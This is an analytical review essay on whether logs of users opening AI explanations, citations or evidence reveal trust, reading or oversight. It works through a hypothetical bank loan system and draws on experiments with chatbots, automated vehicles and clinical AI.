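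The study also compared people who opened explanations with people who had none, not heavy users with light ones. Eye tracking showed that people with a higher need for cognition looked at the explanations longer. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, started from earlier findings that students with low need for cognition or low conscientiousness generally don't ask for explanations. These students interacted more with explanations adapted to them. Differences in use may therefore partly reflect personality or design rather than trust.

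### Weak and missing links

Other studies found little or no link between explanations and trust. In *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots* (Negrilă, 2024), 40 people supervised a robot. One group always saw visual explanations, and the other saw them only on request. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in satisfaction with the explanations.

With 40 people in two groups, only a very large difference was likely to show up. Negrilă took the result to suggest that the number of explanations people requested wasn't a main influence on the collaboration. But comparing the two groups can't settle that, because it doesn't compare people who requested many explanations with people who requested few.

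Spillner and colleagues recorded how long people took to give their final answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people who took longer were slightly more likely to switch to its answer, but the estimate was compatible with no link. Time is also only a rough measure of how much people consulted an explanation.

In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, participants using the chat versions of the system had to view at least two types of explanation before continuing, so the number they viewed is weak evidence of what they wanted to see. None of these studies followed people through their ordinary work, where they might use a system for months without anyone requiring them to look at explanations.

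### Three readings of a positive link

If the bank found that officers who open more explanations trust the system more, one possible reason is that reading an explanation makes officers trust a prediction more, whether or not the prediction is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) raises this possibility about language models, whose explanations may help users notice errors or may "simply persuade users to trust the AI regardless".

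Another reading is that explanations help the officer judge individual predictions. If one shows that the system used two missed payments she had overlooked, she trusts that prediction more. If another shows that the system had an applicant's income wrong, she trusts that prediction less. If the system is usually right, she will see more good reasons than bad ones, and her trust will grow overall.

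It is also possible that people who already trust the system prefer its own account, and that explanations have no effect on trust. An officer who thinks well of the system reads its explanations because she expects them to be worth reading, while a skeptical colleague checks the bank statements instead. This would produce both correlations with trust in *Show me the evidence*, positive for explanations and negative for evidence.

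The readings make different predictions:

| Reading | Effect of reading an explanation of a wrong prediction | Trust before seeing any explanations | If the bank removed the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations persuade | People follow it more | Need not differ between later heavy and light users | Heavy users would come to trust the system less |
| Explanations inform | People follow it less | Need not differ between later heavy and light users | People would be worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones |
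| Trusting people prefer explanations | No change | Already higher among later heavy users | Heavy users would trust the system as much as before |

Some evidence suggests that explanations persuade people to accept the AI's answers. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, participants with no AI experience who saw written explanations switched to the AI's answer 77 percent of the time when it was right and 73 percent of the time when it was wrong. The explanations were convincing but barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. People with AI experience did somewhat better, switching 51 percent of the time when the AI was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and the participants didn't choose whether to see an explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also assigned explanations to people and found that the explanations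 raised adherence to correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent without clearly changing how often people overrode wrong advice.

The evidence that explanations inform users is more mixed. He and colleagues tested how well participants understood which facts mattered to the AI, and those who understood this better made more accurate decisions (*r* = .33). This may be partly because they agreed with the AI more, and the AI was more accurate than people working alone. They were also less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong (*r* = −.30), which is the opposite of what informed users should do.

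*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined how people respond to flawed reasoning from an AI. Contradictions and invented facts lowered trust, so explanations sometimes help people notice that something is wrong, but leaving out a step had little effect. Whether people agreed with the AI's answer influenced their trust most, even when the reasoning was flawed, and the more they agreed, the fewer errors they noticed.

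That last result fits the idea that a favorable opinion comes first. So does a finding by He and colleagues that people who generally trusted automated systems more rated the explanations as more useful (*r* = .42). However, participants answered the trust questionnaire after the task, so a good experience with the explanations could have raised both scores. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* reports a correlation of .71 between trust and how explainable people found the system. But adding explanations didn't significantly raise either score, which suggests that much of the correlation came from a generally good or bad impression of the system.

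To choose between the interpretations for the insolvency experts, we would need to know whether heavier users followed wrong recommendations more or less often, and what they had thought of the system beforehand. *Show me the evidence* allows a better guess. If explanations had persuaded people, the two groups with real explanations should have trusted the AI more than the group without them, but they did not trust it significantly more. The study could have missed a small effect, but the most likely interpretation of the .26 is that people who already trusted the AI were more willing to believe its explanations.

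## Checking as a sign of distrust

Someone who trusts her accountant doesn't go through the receipts. If opening an explanation is like going through the receipts, the loan officers who open the most explanations should be the ones who trust the system least. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. The more a person trusts someone with a task, the less she checks how they are doing it.
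2. Opening an explanation is a way of checking on the system.
3. Officers who open more explanations than their colleagues do so because they have more doubts, rather than because of their habits, the bank's rules or the applications they happen to get.

There is reasonable evidence that people watch a machine less when they trust it more, though the link is fairly weak. The other two premises are harder to defend.

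### Baier on trust and vigilance

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of trust as anti-monitoring from the philosopher Annette Baier. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier describes trust as letting others take care of something we care about, with some discretion over how they do it, though she doesn't use the term "anti-monitoring". For example, she trusts her plumber to do whatever is safe and necessary to clear the drains, because she doesn't know enough to instruct him. This leaves her vulnerable, since he could do harm and hide it. A client who insisted on approving every step would leave the plumber no discretion, and so wouldn't be trusting him with much.

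Baier comes closer to anti-monitoring in *Trust*, a pair of lectures from 1991. She calls trust "an alternative to vigilance" and suggests that to trust someone with a matter is to see no need, for a while, to check up on them. Yet in both the essay and the lectures, she allows that people can trust and check at the same time. In the essay, a husband who suspects that his wife's motives are mixed can sensibly go on trusting her "while increasing his vigilance". In the lectures, people normally trust others on some matters and check them carefully on others. A surprise visit to check on a babysitter would be offensive, but arranging to phone a new one during the evening is only sensible.

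Similarly, a loan officer might trust the system to weigh debt against income but not trust the bank's staff to have typed in the figures correctly. She would then open many explanations to look for typing errors, while a colleague who thought the whole system useless might open none. Opening them would show that her trust has limits, but not that she trusts the system less than her colleague does.

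Baier's account may also not apply to software. She holds that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will. Kant's neighbors, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. A credit model has no good will, so in Baier's terms the officer relies on it without trusting it, although she may trust the people who built it.

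Checking software is probably a weaker sign of distrust than checking a person. Baier points out that a builder may refuse to finish a job if the client stands over her and questions every move, so a client with only slight doubts has a reason to keep them to himself. An officer risks no such reaction from software and can check it on a whim.

Experiments can test whether people who trust an AI more check its explanations less, but only if trust is defined as an attitude. If trust were defined as not checking, opening explanations more often would mean lower trust by definition.

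### Watching machines

Most of the experiments come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), people ran a simulated pasteurizing plant, which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. They used the automation when they trusted it and took over when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. The study is now dated as evidence about industrial control, but later researchers have often looked for the same pattern in other machines.

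Many studies of checking track people's eyes. In driving simulators, people who report more trust in an automated car have tended to look up less often from other tasks, and people have also looked up less as their trust grew over a session. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) cites Hergeth's suggestion, from work on drivers' gaze, that gaze measures trust more directly than many other behaviors do. The review cautions that a glance is informative only when trust in the automation is relevant to what the person is doing.

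*Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* reports 18 correlations between pedestrians' trust in self-driving vehicles and the time they spent looking at the vehicles or checking for them. Sixteen were negative, as expected if people check less when they trust more, but only three were statistically significant. The strongest was −.34, so trust accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in looking. While people were crossing the road and depended on the vehicles to stop, all six correlations were negative. While they were busy with a task at the roadside, the correlations ranged from −.16 to .13, and none was significant.

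Weak correlations like these are common when researchers compare how people feel about a machine with how they use it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of whether people who trust automation more also depend on it more, and found a quite low correlation on average. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

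A clear link between trust and monitoring can also arise because something else changes both. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people rode in a simulated self-driving car with a tablet they could watch YouTube on. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly four times, and the researchers told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove.

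| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42 percent | 27 percent |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The same people trusted the car less and watched the road more when the drive was riskier. Lower trust may have made them watch more, but a driver in heavy rain with money at stake has good reason to watch the road however much she trusts the car. A very large loan could affect an officer at the bank in the same way. Ebinger and colleagues also note that several earlier driving studies found a correlation between trust and monitoring, while others found none.

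Time can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Automation to autonomy* (Sato, Chancey and Yamani, 2025), people trusted an automated agent more as the session went on and paid less and less attention to its signaling system. Growing trust might explain the falling attention, but so might boredom or tiredness. Officers at the bank would probably open fewer explanations after their first few months because they had seen most of what the explanations contain. If the system also proved reliable over those months, openings would fall as trust rose, even if neither affected the other.

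The kind of trust also seems to matter. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that measured trust in how well the automation performs, in how it works, and in the purpose behind it. People who had more trust in its performance looked at it less often, but the researchers found no such link for the other two kinds of trust. Explanations mostly concern how a system works, so they bear most directly on a kind of trust for which no link was found, although three experiments could easily miss a small one.

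At least one experiment found evidence of the opposite. For a 2005 master's thesis, Drzakowski had 253 students search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with the optional help of an automatic screener. Trust in the screener increased both their use and their monitoring of it. A possible reason is that people who refuse to use a machine have nothing to monitor, just as an officer who has given up on the system has no reason to click "why?".

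Human-factors researchers often worry about complacency, which means checking too little. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* (2021), drivers with low trust scanned the road more often and found the drive more mentally demanding, while drivers with high trust were more relaxed and spent more time watching videos. Whether the relaxed drivers were complacent depends on how well the car drove itself. Similarly, if an officer opens almost no explanations, her opening rate doesn't show whether her trust is well placed. The rate would be the same whether the system is almost always right or she has never noticed its mistakes.

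### Hovering over citations

Ding and colleagues tested the anti-monitoring idea on a chatbot. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people online, who each typed in ten questions of their own choice. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 answered, and the researchers cut any answer longer than three sentences. They randomly assigned people to see answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were the top results of a Google search on the answer's text, but some participants instead got random citations taken from the results for earlier participants' questions.

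Citations appeared as numbers in brackets. Hovering over a number showed the web address, and the researchers counted this as checking the citation. After each answer, people rated their trust in it on a slider from 1 to 10.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones. The researchers randomly assigned who saw citations, so these differences were caused by showing citations, unlike the correlations in the driving studies.

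Yet people hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10 percent, so most of the extra trust must have come from answers whose citations nobody checked. The option to check seems to reassure people even when they don't use it. Ding and colleagues had predicted this, and they suggest that a citation also works as social proof, a sign that somebody else stands behind the answer. Either way, a "why?" link could raise trust among officers who never click it. The bank's log would then record almost no openings, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the explanations had made no difference.

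Participants trusted the answers they checked less, after the researchers adjusted for demographics, whether the answer had citations and whether those citations were random. This is the result that best fits the anti-monitoring view. The paper's abstract describes it as "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", but nobody measured trust before participants hovered over the citations, so the study could not observe a decrease. It found a correlation between hovering and the trust rating that participants gave afterwards.

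People may have hovered over citations because they doubted the answer, as the anti-monitoring view holds. They may also have hovered out of curiosity, seen an irrelevant web address, and then begun to doubt the answer. For example, someone who asks how far away the moon is might get a sensible answer with a citation that leads to a recipe site. If she rated the answer low after seeing that address, checking would have caused the low rating.

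Random citations lowered trust compared with valid ones, even though a person who never hovers over a citation sees only a number in brackets and can't tell the two kinds apart. Unless that difference is due to chance, it must come from people who looked at the citations in that answer or an earlier one. So some of the doubt probably came from what people found when they looked.

A sharper test would compare the gap in trust between checked and unchecked answers for valid and random citations. The gap should be about the same for both if prior doubt fully explains it, but larger for random citations if their irrelevance caused the doubt. Checked answers with random citations received an average rating of 7.55, which isn't significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This could mean that an irrelevant source cancels the benefit of having a citation, or that the people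 who checked were already doubtful.

All of these results are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The comparison of zero, one and five citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so someone who rated everything a 9 would count as ten separate pieces of evidence. The same problem probably affects the result about checking, which also mixes differences between people with differences among one person's answers.

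The experiment also gives reasons to reject the idea that people who check often are simply more doubtful. Men, liberals and people living in cities were more likely to check citations, but none of these groups trusted the answers significantly less. People shown five citations checked more than people shown one, and their trust was no lower. Because so few people checked at all, this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of checking, but it does show that the number of checks can depend on how much there is to check. Opening rates at the bank will likewise differ if some officers see five explanations per application and others see one.

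### Asking the system or checking the evidence

The premise that opening an explanation is a way of checking on the system confuses asking the system to explain itself with looking at other evidence. A client who suspects his accountant can ask her to explain a figure, or he can look at the receipts. If he thinks she is careless or dishonest, he has little reason to believe her explanation. The receipts don't depend on her word in the same way, so they become more useful to him as his doubts grow.

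The system supplies the explanation as well as the prediction. The loan officer may see on the factor list that two missed payments counted against the applicant, but she has to look at the bank statements to find out whether he missed them. If she doubts the system, she has a reason to prefer the statements to the explanation. This could explain why *Show me the evidence* found that trust was associated with more use of explanations and less use of evidence.

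In the older studies, the drivers were watching the road and the plant operators were watching the plant, rather than reading the machine's account of its own decisions. These experiments therefore suggest that officers who distrust the system will spend more time on applicants' documents, but offer much less support for the idea that they will click "why?" more often.

The citations in the chatbot experiment fall between explanations and evidence. To a user, a citation looks like the system's account of where its answer came from, and it points to a page that could serve as evidence. But the researchers found the pages after GPT-4 wrote the answer, so even the valid citations didn't show what the answer was based on. People who hovered over a citation saw only the page's address, so they were mostly finding out what kind of source the system seemed to have used.

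An explanation can still help someone check a prediction. If the factor list includes eleven missed payments and the officer has just seen only one in the applicant's file, she catches the error without opening anything else. Participants in the maze experiments could check the highlighted paths this way because the walls were on the same screen. Explanations are most useful for checking when the reader has the evidence in front of her or already knows the facts. They can also show her where to look. An officer who doubts a rating might open the explanation first, see two missed payments listed for March, and then open the March statement.

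So doubt can send people to explanations as well as to evidence, and the opposite correlations in *Show me the evidence* may not appear everywhere. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen officers a reason to doubt the system, such as a few obviously wrong predictions, and recording whether they turn to its explanations or to the documents. If these officers opened more documents but no more explanations, the bank could treat heavy use of documents as a possible sign of distrust, but would have no reason to treat clicks on "why?" the same way.

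## What a logged opening records

Anyone who infers trust or doubt from clicks on "why?" has to assume that officers read what they open. That assumption would have failed in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues. Software that logged each display of an explanation would have recorded an opening every time, but 87 percent of the participants who got the hidden instruction missed it.

That figure probably exaggerates how little people read. The instruction was to give an answer that contradicted both the data and the AI, so some participants may have read it and refused. It also appeared in the easiest case, and the researchers later concluded that they had hidden it too well. But the participants weren't careless in general, since the researchers had removed the 8.7 percent who failed an ordinary attention check in the questionnaire. Across the whole experiment, people spent less than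 five seconds on the explanation in 44.8 percent of cases.

### Clicks, hovers and seconds

In their survey of user studies, Zhang and colleagues list interaction time and interaction patterns among the usual measures. A log of explanation use can record clicks, hovers, how long a panel stayed open (often called dwell time) and which type of explanation the user chose.

Even a logged click, which looks like the most deliberate of these, may not mean that someone wanted to see the explanation. Some software opens panels by itself, for instance on every loan above a certain size, and may log this in the same way as a click. People also click to get something out of the way. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests job vacancies to different groups of people. All participants first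 had to click through a tutorial of pop-ups, and some hurried through it without trying the features it described.

Click logs can also miss reading. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 430,000 logged interactions with Asta, a pair of AI tools for finding and summarizing scientific papers. One of the tools writes reports in collapsible sections, each with a one-sentence summary that is visible while the section is closed. Someone could read every summary without the log recording any section as opened. Similarly, if the link text at the bank were "why? High debt for income", many officers would get all they needed without clicking.

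Researchers also interpret similar logged events in opposite ways. Haddad and colleagues count clicks on links to papers as a sign that their tool, Asta, succeeded, because users who click are more likely to come back. Ding and colleagues count hovers over citations as monitoring, and so as a sign of low trust. Both choices are reasonable in their settings, since people use Asta to find papers, while Ding's participants already had their answers.

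Hovers are easier to produce by accident, because the pointer may cross a citation on its way to something else. This may partly explain why Ding's participants checked more with five citations than with one. Even a deliberate hover showed only a web address, so a citation could count as checked without anyone having read any of the source.

Dwell time measures how long the panel was open. Nobody reads a paragraph in half a second, so very short openings can be ruled out as reading. A long opening, however, may include time the officer spent on the phone or at lunch. Software can detect when she switches to another tab, as the FairAware logs did, but not when she looks away from the screen.

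Dwell time also depends on the format of the explanation. In Spillner's experiment, people took 1.9 times as long over their final answer with highlighted data as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text, though all three formats contained the same information. A bank that replaced its charts with paragraphs would probably see dwell time rise even if its officers were no more interested. Slower answers weren't more accurate either. Participants got 75 percent of their final answers right when they took less than two seconds and 67 percent when they took more than 20, perhaps because they spent longer on the harder cases.

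Recording the type of explanation helps, because an officer who opens a factor list may want something different from one who follows a link to a bank statement. But if the panel has tabs, the first tab opens with the panel, so its type will be logged most often whether or not officers wanted it.

Other errors come from how the office works. Two officers may discuss an application at one screen, and the log will record the opening only for whoever was signed in. An officer may have read the explanation in a printed case file or heard a colleague describe it. Or she may know from the last 50 applications how a short time in the current job affects the system's prediction, and not need to open the explanation again.

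It is also easy to calculate the opening rate wrongly, because many logs have a row for each click but none for the cases where there was nothing to click. Suppose the "why?" link appears only when the system's rating is "decline", and two officers each handle 100 applications:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a link | 40 | 80 |
| Explanations opened | 20 | 28 |
| Openings per 100 applications | 20 | 28 |
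| Openings per 100 links | 50 | 35 |

B opened more explanations, but A was more likely to open one when she had the chance. An analyst who wants to know which of them is keener on explanations needs the last row, and calculating it requires a record of when the link appeared.

### How often people open what is on offer

Published opening rates range from about 1 percent to well over half, partly because researchers count different things. In Ding's study, for example, participants checked citations in about 10 percent of answers, but 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42 percent) checked at least once.

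*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. Four of the model's answers came with links to three outside websites. Participants clicked at least one link for 22 to 28 percent of these answers, depending on whether the model was right and whether it gave an explanation. They clicked no more often when the model was wrong, which is when the links would have helped them most.

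Those averages describe few of the participants. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link and 45 clicked in all four tasks. These 45 accounted for 57 percent of the tasks in which a participant clicked. If officers at the bank are similar, an opening rate of 25 percent could mean that most officers never open explanations and a few always do.

In *Show me the evidence*, the AI's two source documents opened inside the page. There, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for all eight claims, and only three of the 208 never opened any. Counting people makes the three experiments easier to compare, although the number of chances to open something still differs:

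| Experiment | What people could open | Chances | Opened something at least once | Opened something every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | A web address, by hovering | 10 answers | 42 percent | Not reported |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Outside websites, by clicking a link | 4 answers | 39 percent | 15 percent |
| *Show me the evidence* | Two documents on the same page | 8 claims | 99 percent | At least 64 percent |

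The first two figures are close once the unit is the same, and the third is still far higher. The researchers behind the third suggest that having the documents on the same page saved effort, that the explanations pointed people to the documents, and that fact-checking may have felt more important than answering trivia questions. The saved effort is the most convincing reason. Pointers in the explanations can't be the main reason, because 83 percent of the people with no real explanation opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the groups with explanations. Importance alone doesn't seem to be enough, because the paper cites an earlier experiment in which people clicked on sources only about 7 percent of the time when the questions were about health.

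The task may also have encouraged checking, because offering the option to do more research suggests that the AI's verdict might not be good enough. A loan officer working through a queue of applications doesn't get that reminder.

People seem to open much less outside experiments. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1 percent of visits to a results page with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of these visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. The figures evidently come from the browsing data behind a 2025 Pew Research Center report, which tracked 900 US adults in March of that year. Google called that report's set of searches "skewed" and unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews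 reduce clicks by half*. That objection matters more for the comparison between pages with and without summaries than for the 1 percent figure, because the true rate would still be very low even if it were several times that.

For chatbots, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used browsing records from US desktop computers. From October 2024 to July 2025, 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website. In July 2025 alone, 1.3 percent of messages did. Part of the gap again comes from the difference in units, because a session can contain many messages.

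Many of the ChatGPT answers had no sources, so neither ChatGPT figure measures how often people open sources they can see. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that ChatGPT gave no sources for any of the study's questions in the summer of 2024, even with web browsing switched on. The browsing records don't show whether a person who opened no source had been given a link.

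Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, avoid most of this problem by watching 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Hover and click rates stayed below 25 percent for every chatbot, even though judging accuracy was the whole task. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 percent for hovers and 12 percent for clicks. Ouyang and Narechania warn that pointer activity doesn't fully capture what users pay attention to, and only seven of the nine chatbots showed anything when users hovered.

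Almost all of these figures concern sources and documents, which are evidence or links to evidence, so none of them predicts how often officers would click "why?". They do suggest screen design has a very large effect on opening rates. If one branch of the bank had a 10 percent opening rate and another had 60 percent, the analyst should compare their software before comparing their officers' trust.

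### Looking without understanding

Some studies have measured more than the opening itself. In the FairAware study, 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers used the dashboard to find out which groups the algorithm disadvantaged. Hovering over a fairness score showed a one-sentence explanation, and clicking opened a detailed graph. These explanations concerned the fairness scores, not individual predictions. Verheyden and colleagues logged hovers, clicks and page visits, and tested participants' understanding before and after with nine mostly open-ended questions.

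The median score rose only from 39.6 to 43.2 percent, and people who hovered, clicked or visited pages more did not understand the scores significantly better. A weak link could easily go undetected in a sample of 70, but a strong one would probably have shown up. The researchers' explanation is that some people hovered because they were curious and others because they were lost. If the curious understood more than average and the lost understood less, the number of hovers would be a poor measure of understanding.

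Participants' reports of what had helped them were inconclusive. The 28 who named the page of definitions as one of the most helpful parts scored 45.0 percent on the test, and the others scored 45.3 percent. Seven people named a page about the causes of bias as most helpful, but only two of them had used it for its intended task.

Even so, 42 of the 70 participants completed the main task, correctly naming the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic they had chosen, such as age. Scores on the understanding test didn't predict who would succeed, but time spent on the task did. The dashboard showed which groups had the worst scores, so people could find the right answer without knowing what the scores meant. Similarly, a loan officer could see a long red bar next to "missed payments" and correctly name that factor to the applicant without knowing how the system had weighed it.

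Eye tracking is a closer measure of reading than pointer tracking. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had 19 intensive-care physicians treat six simulated patients with sepsis while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The physicians chose doses of two treatments, then saw an AI's recommendation on a large screen, surrounded by four kinds of explanation, and could revise the doses. Later they rated how useful each explanation was.

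The ratings did not correlate with how often physicians had looked at the explanations. They gave the lowest rating, 1.4 out of 4, to an explanation that described similar cases from the AI's training data. Yet for its size on the screen, it got the most attention of the four, about 6.1 times what chance would predict, compared with 3.3 times for a chart of the most important factors. It had more text than the chart, so it took longer to read. A designer with only the gaze data might have kept the explanation that physicians found least useful.

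With 19 physicians, the absence of a correlation is weak evidence that none exists. Nagendran and colleagues also cite Cao and Huang's spatial puzzle experiment, in which people who looked longer at the AI's recommendation agreed with it more and felt they relied on it more, but didn't report more trust. Even a perfect record of where people looked might therefore be a better guide to agreement than to trust.

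The eye-tracking study in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* shows something else that a log of openings would miss, namely what people stop looking at. Sixteen nurses and ward managers each judged six suggested changes to a shift plan with explanations and six without. The figures for gaze are medians, and those for acceptance are averages:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
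|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the advice | 18.8 percent | 23.7 percent |
| Share of gaze on the shift plan | 71.2 percent | 63.5 percent |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.44 | 4.50 |

The explanations were only a few words long, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The researchers measured gaze on the advice and its explanations together, so some of the extra attention may have gone to the advice itself. Still, a log of openings would have recorded the new interest in explanations but missed the drop in attention to the shift plan, and a manager could easily have mistaken that interest for more careful work.

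*Show me the evidence* allows a similar comparison for documents because participants reported what they based each decision on. Almost everyone opened at least one document for each claim, but people reported using the evidence in only 67.8 percent of their decisions. So in roughly three decisions out of ten, someone opened a document but reported not using it. They may have found nothing relevant in it or opened it out of habit.

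The groups that opened the most documents didn't report using them the most, either. People without a real explanation reported using the evidence in 67.8 percent of decisions, and 83 percent of them opened every document. People with an explanation of the verdict reported using the evidence in 71.0 percent of decisions, though only 57 percent of them opened every document. The explanation may have shown them which document to read, so they opened fewer that they didn't need. Self-reports are fallible, as the earlier figures from this experiment showed, but this comparison gives no reason to treat the number of documents opened as the number used.

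However, many of the source clicks in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* probably did lead to reading. Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked a source and 1.08 minutes when they had sources but didn't click, and an extra minute is long enough to read something. In addition, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected the model's answer when it conflicted with the sources. Participants were also right more often after clicking (60.1 percent versus 49.2 percent), but the clicks may not have caused the improvement, because more careful people may both click more and answer better.

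### What a missing opening can show

A log is better evidence of what officers didn't read than of what they did. If opening the panel is the only way to see an explanation, an officer who never opened it can't have read it. But a logged opening doesn't show whether the officer studied the explanation, glanced at it or turned to something else without reading it.

If the log is complete and officers can see an explanation only by opening it, the opening rate is an upper limit on the reading rate. Let *o* be the share of applications for which an officer opens the explanation, and *r* the share for which she reads it. Then *0 ≤ r ≤ o*. An officer who opens 30 explanations in 100 applications may have read any number of them from 0 to 30. If she read five, and a colleague opened 15 and read them all, she opened twice as many explanations as her colleague but read a third as many.

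The time an explanation was open can further lower the limit on how much of it someone could have read. Adults read roughly four words a second, so the loan officer who had an explanation open for nine seconds could have read about 36 words. She can't have read all of a 150-word justification, though she may have found the one sentence she needed. This method is much less useful for charts, which people can take in at a glance.

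An officer may have seen an explanation without a logged opening if explanations are also available in a printed file or on a colleague's screen, or if the software sometimes loses events. An analyst should check these possibilities before treating a missing opening as evidence that an officer did not see the explanation, for example by opening a few explanations and checking whether they all appear in the log.

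These errors also affect any correlation between openings and trust. Suppose officers who read more explanations trust the system more, with a correlation of .4, and openings correlate with reading at .6. If openings are related to trust only through reading, their correlation with trust is .6 × .4 = .24. Reading would account for 16 percent of the variation in trust, but openings for only about 6 percent. A weak correlation in a log can therefore occur even when the link between reading and trust is fairly strong.

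The errors could weaken the correlation or even reverse it. Officers who distrust the system may open every explanation without reading it, so that nobody can accuse them of ignoring it. With enough officers like that, opening explanations could be associated with lower trust even if reading them was associated with higher trust.

### Logs as proof of oversight

The difference between opening and reading matters when an organization offers its logs as proof that people are supervising an AI system. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Verheyden and colleagues argue that a confident user who skimmed a dashboard once without understanding its metrics doesn't meet that requirement. This is their interpretation of the law, but any organization that has to demonstrate human review faces the same difficulty, because a log of openings doesn't show whether anyone read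 the material.

Suppose an auditor asks whether the bank's officers review the applications that the system rates "decline". The log shows that one officer accepted 60 of these ratings in two minutes and opened no explanations or documents. At two seconds each, she can't have reviewed the applications individually then. Unless she reviewed them earlier outside the system, the auditor can conclude that nobody did.

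Another officer opened every explanation for nine seconds and then accepted the rating. His record looks much better, but he may have read the main reason each time or just clicked and waited. If the bank announces that an opening counts as a review, even officers who don't intend to read will have a reason to click. The opening rate will then rise, and each opening will be weaker evidence of reading than before.

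The absence of openings doesn't prove a lack of oversight either, because people can catch a mistake without an explanation. In the sepsis experiment, two of the AI's six recommendations were dangerous. For a drug that raises blood pressure, physicians' final doses differed from the recommendation by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when it was dangerous, compared with 0.04 when it was safe. For intravenous fluids, the difference was about the same whether the recommendation was dangerous or safe. Physicians also looked at the AI's screen more often when the advice was dangerous, but nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation, not the explanations. They apparently recognized a bad dose from their own training. An experienced loan officer might likewise reject an absurd rating without clicking "why?".

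The bank would get better evidence of oversight by testing what officers notice. Verheyden and colleagues suggest putting short questions into the workflow, such as whether a score would rise or fall if one of its components got worse. The bank could also mix a few fictitious applications with known errors into the officers' queues. For example, an explanation might list eleven missed payments where the file shows one. If an officer opens that explanation and still accepts the rating, the bank knows that the officer opened it without properly reviewing it.

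## Why acceptance and opening rates do not reveal trust

Even if the bank could confirm that its officers read every explanation they opened, an analyst inferring trust from the log would still have to assume that accepted predictions influenced the decisions, that this influence came from trust, and that opening explanations contributed to it. Each of these assumptions can be false even when the log is complete and accurate.

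### The same acceptance rate from different behavior

Suppose Ana, a loan officer, decides on each of 100 applications before she sees the system's prediction. The prediction matches her decision in 70 cases. In the other 30, she switches to the prediction 12 times, so she accepts 82 of the 100 predictions. But a prediction could change her mind only in the 30 cases where it differed from her decision. Her switch rate, the share of those 30 cases in which she switched, is 40 percent.

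Two of her colleagues have the same acceptance rate:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the prediction beforehand | 70 | 80 | 55 |
| Disagreed beforehand | 30 | 20 | 45 |
| Switched to the prediction | 12 | 2 | 27 |
| Acceptance rate | 82 percent | 82 percent | 82 percent |
| Switch rate | 40 percent | 10 percent | 60 percent |

The access log shows 82 accepted predictions each for Ben, who almost never changes his mind, and Carla, who usually does. Let *s* be the share of predictions an officer accepts and *a* the share she already agreed with before seeing them. If she never abandons a prediction she agreed with, her switch rate is *(s − a)/(1 − a)*. The log records *s* but not *a*, so when *s* is 82 percent, *a* could be anywhere from 0 to 82 percent, and the switch rate anywhere from 82 percent down to 0.

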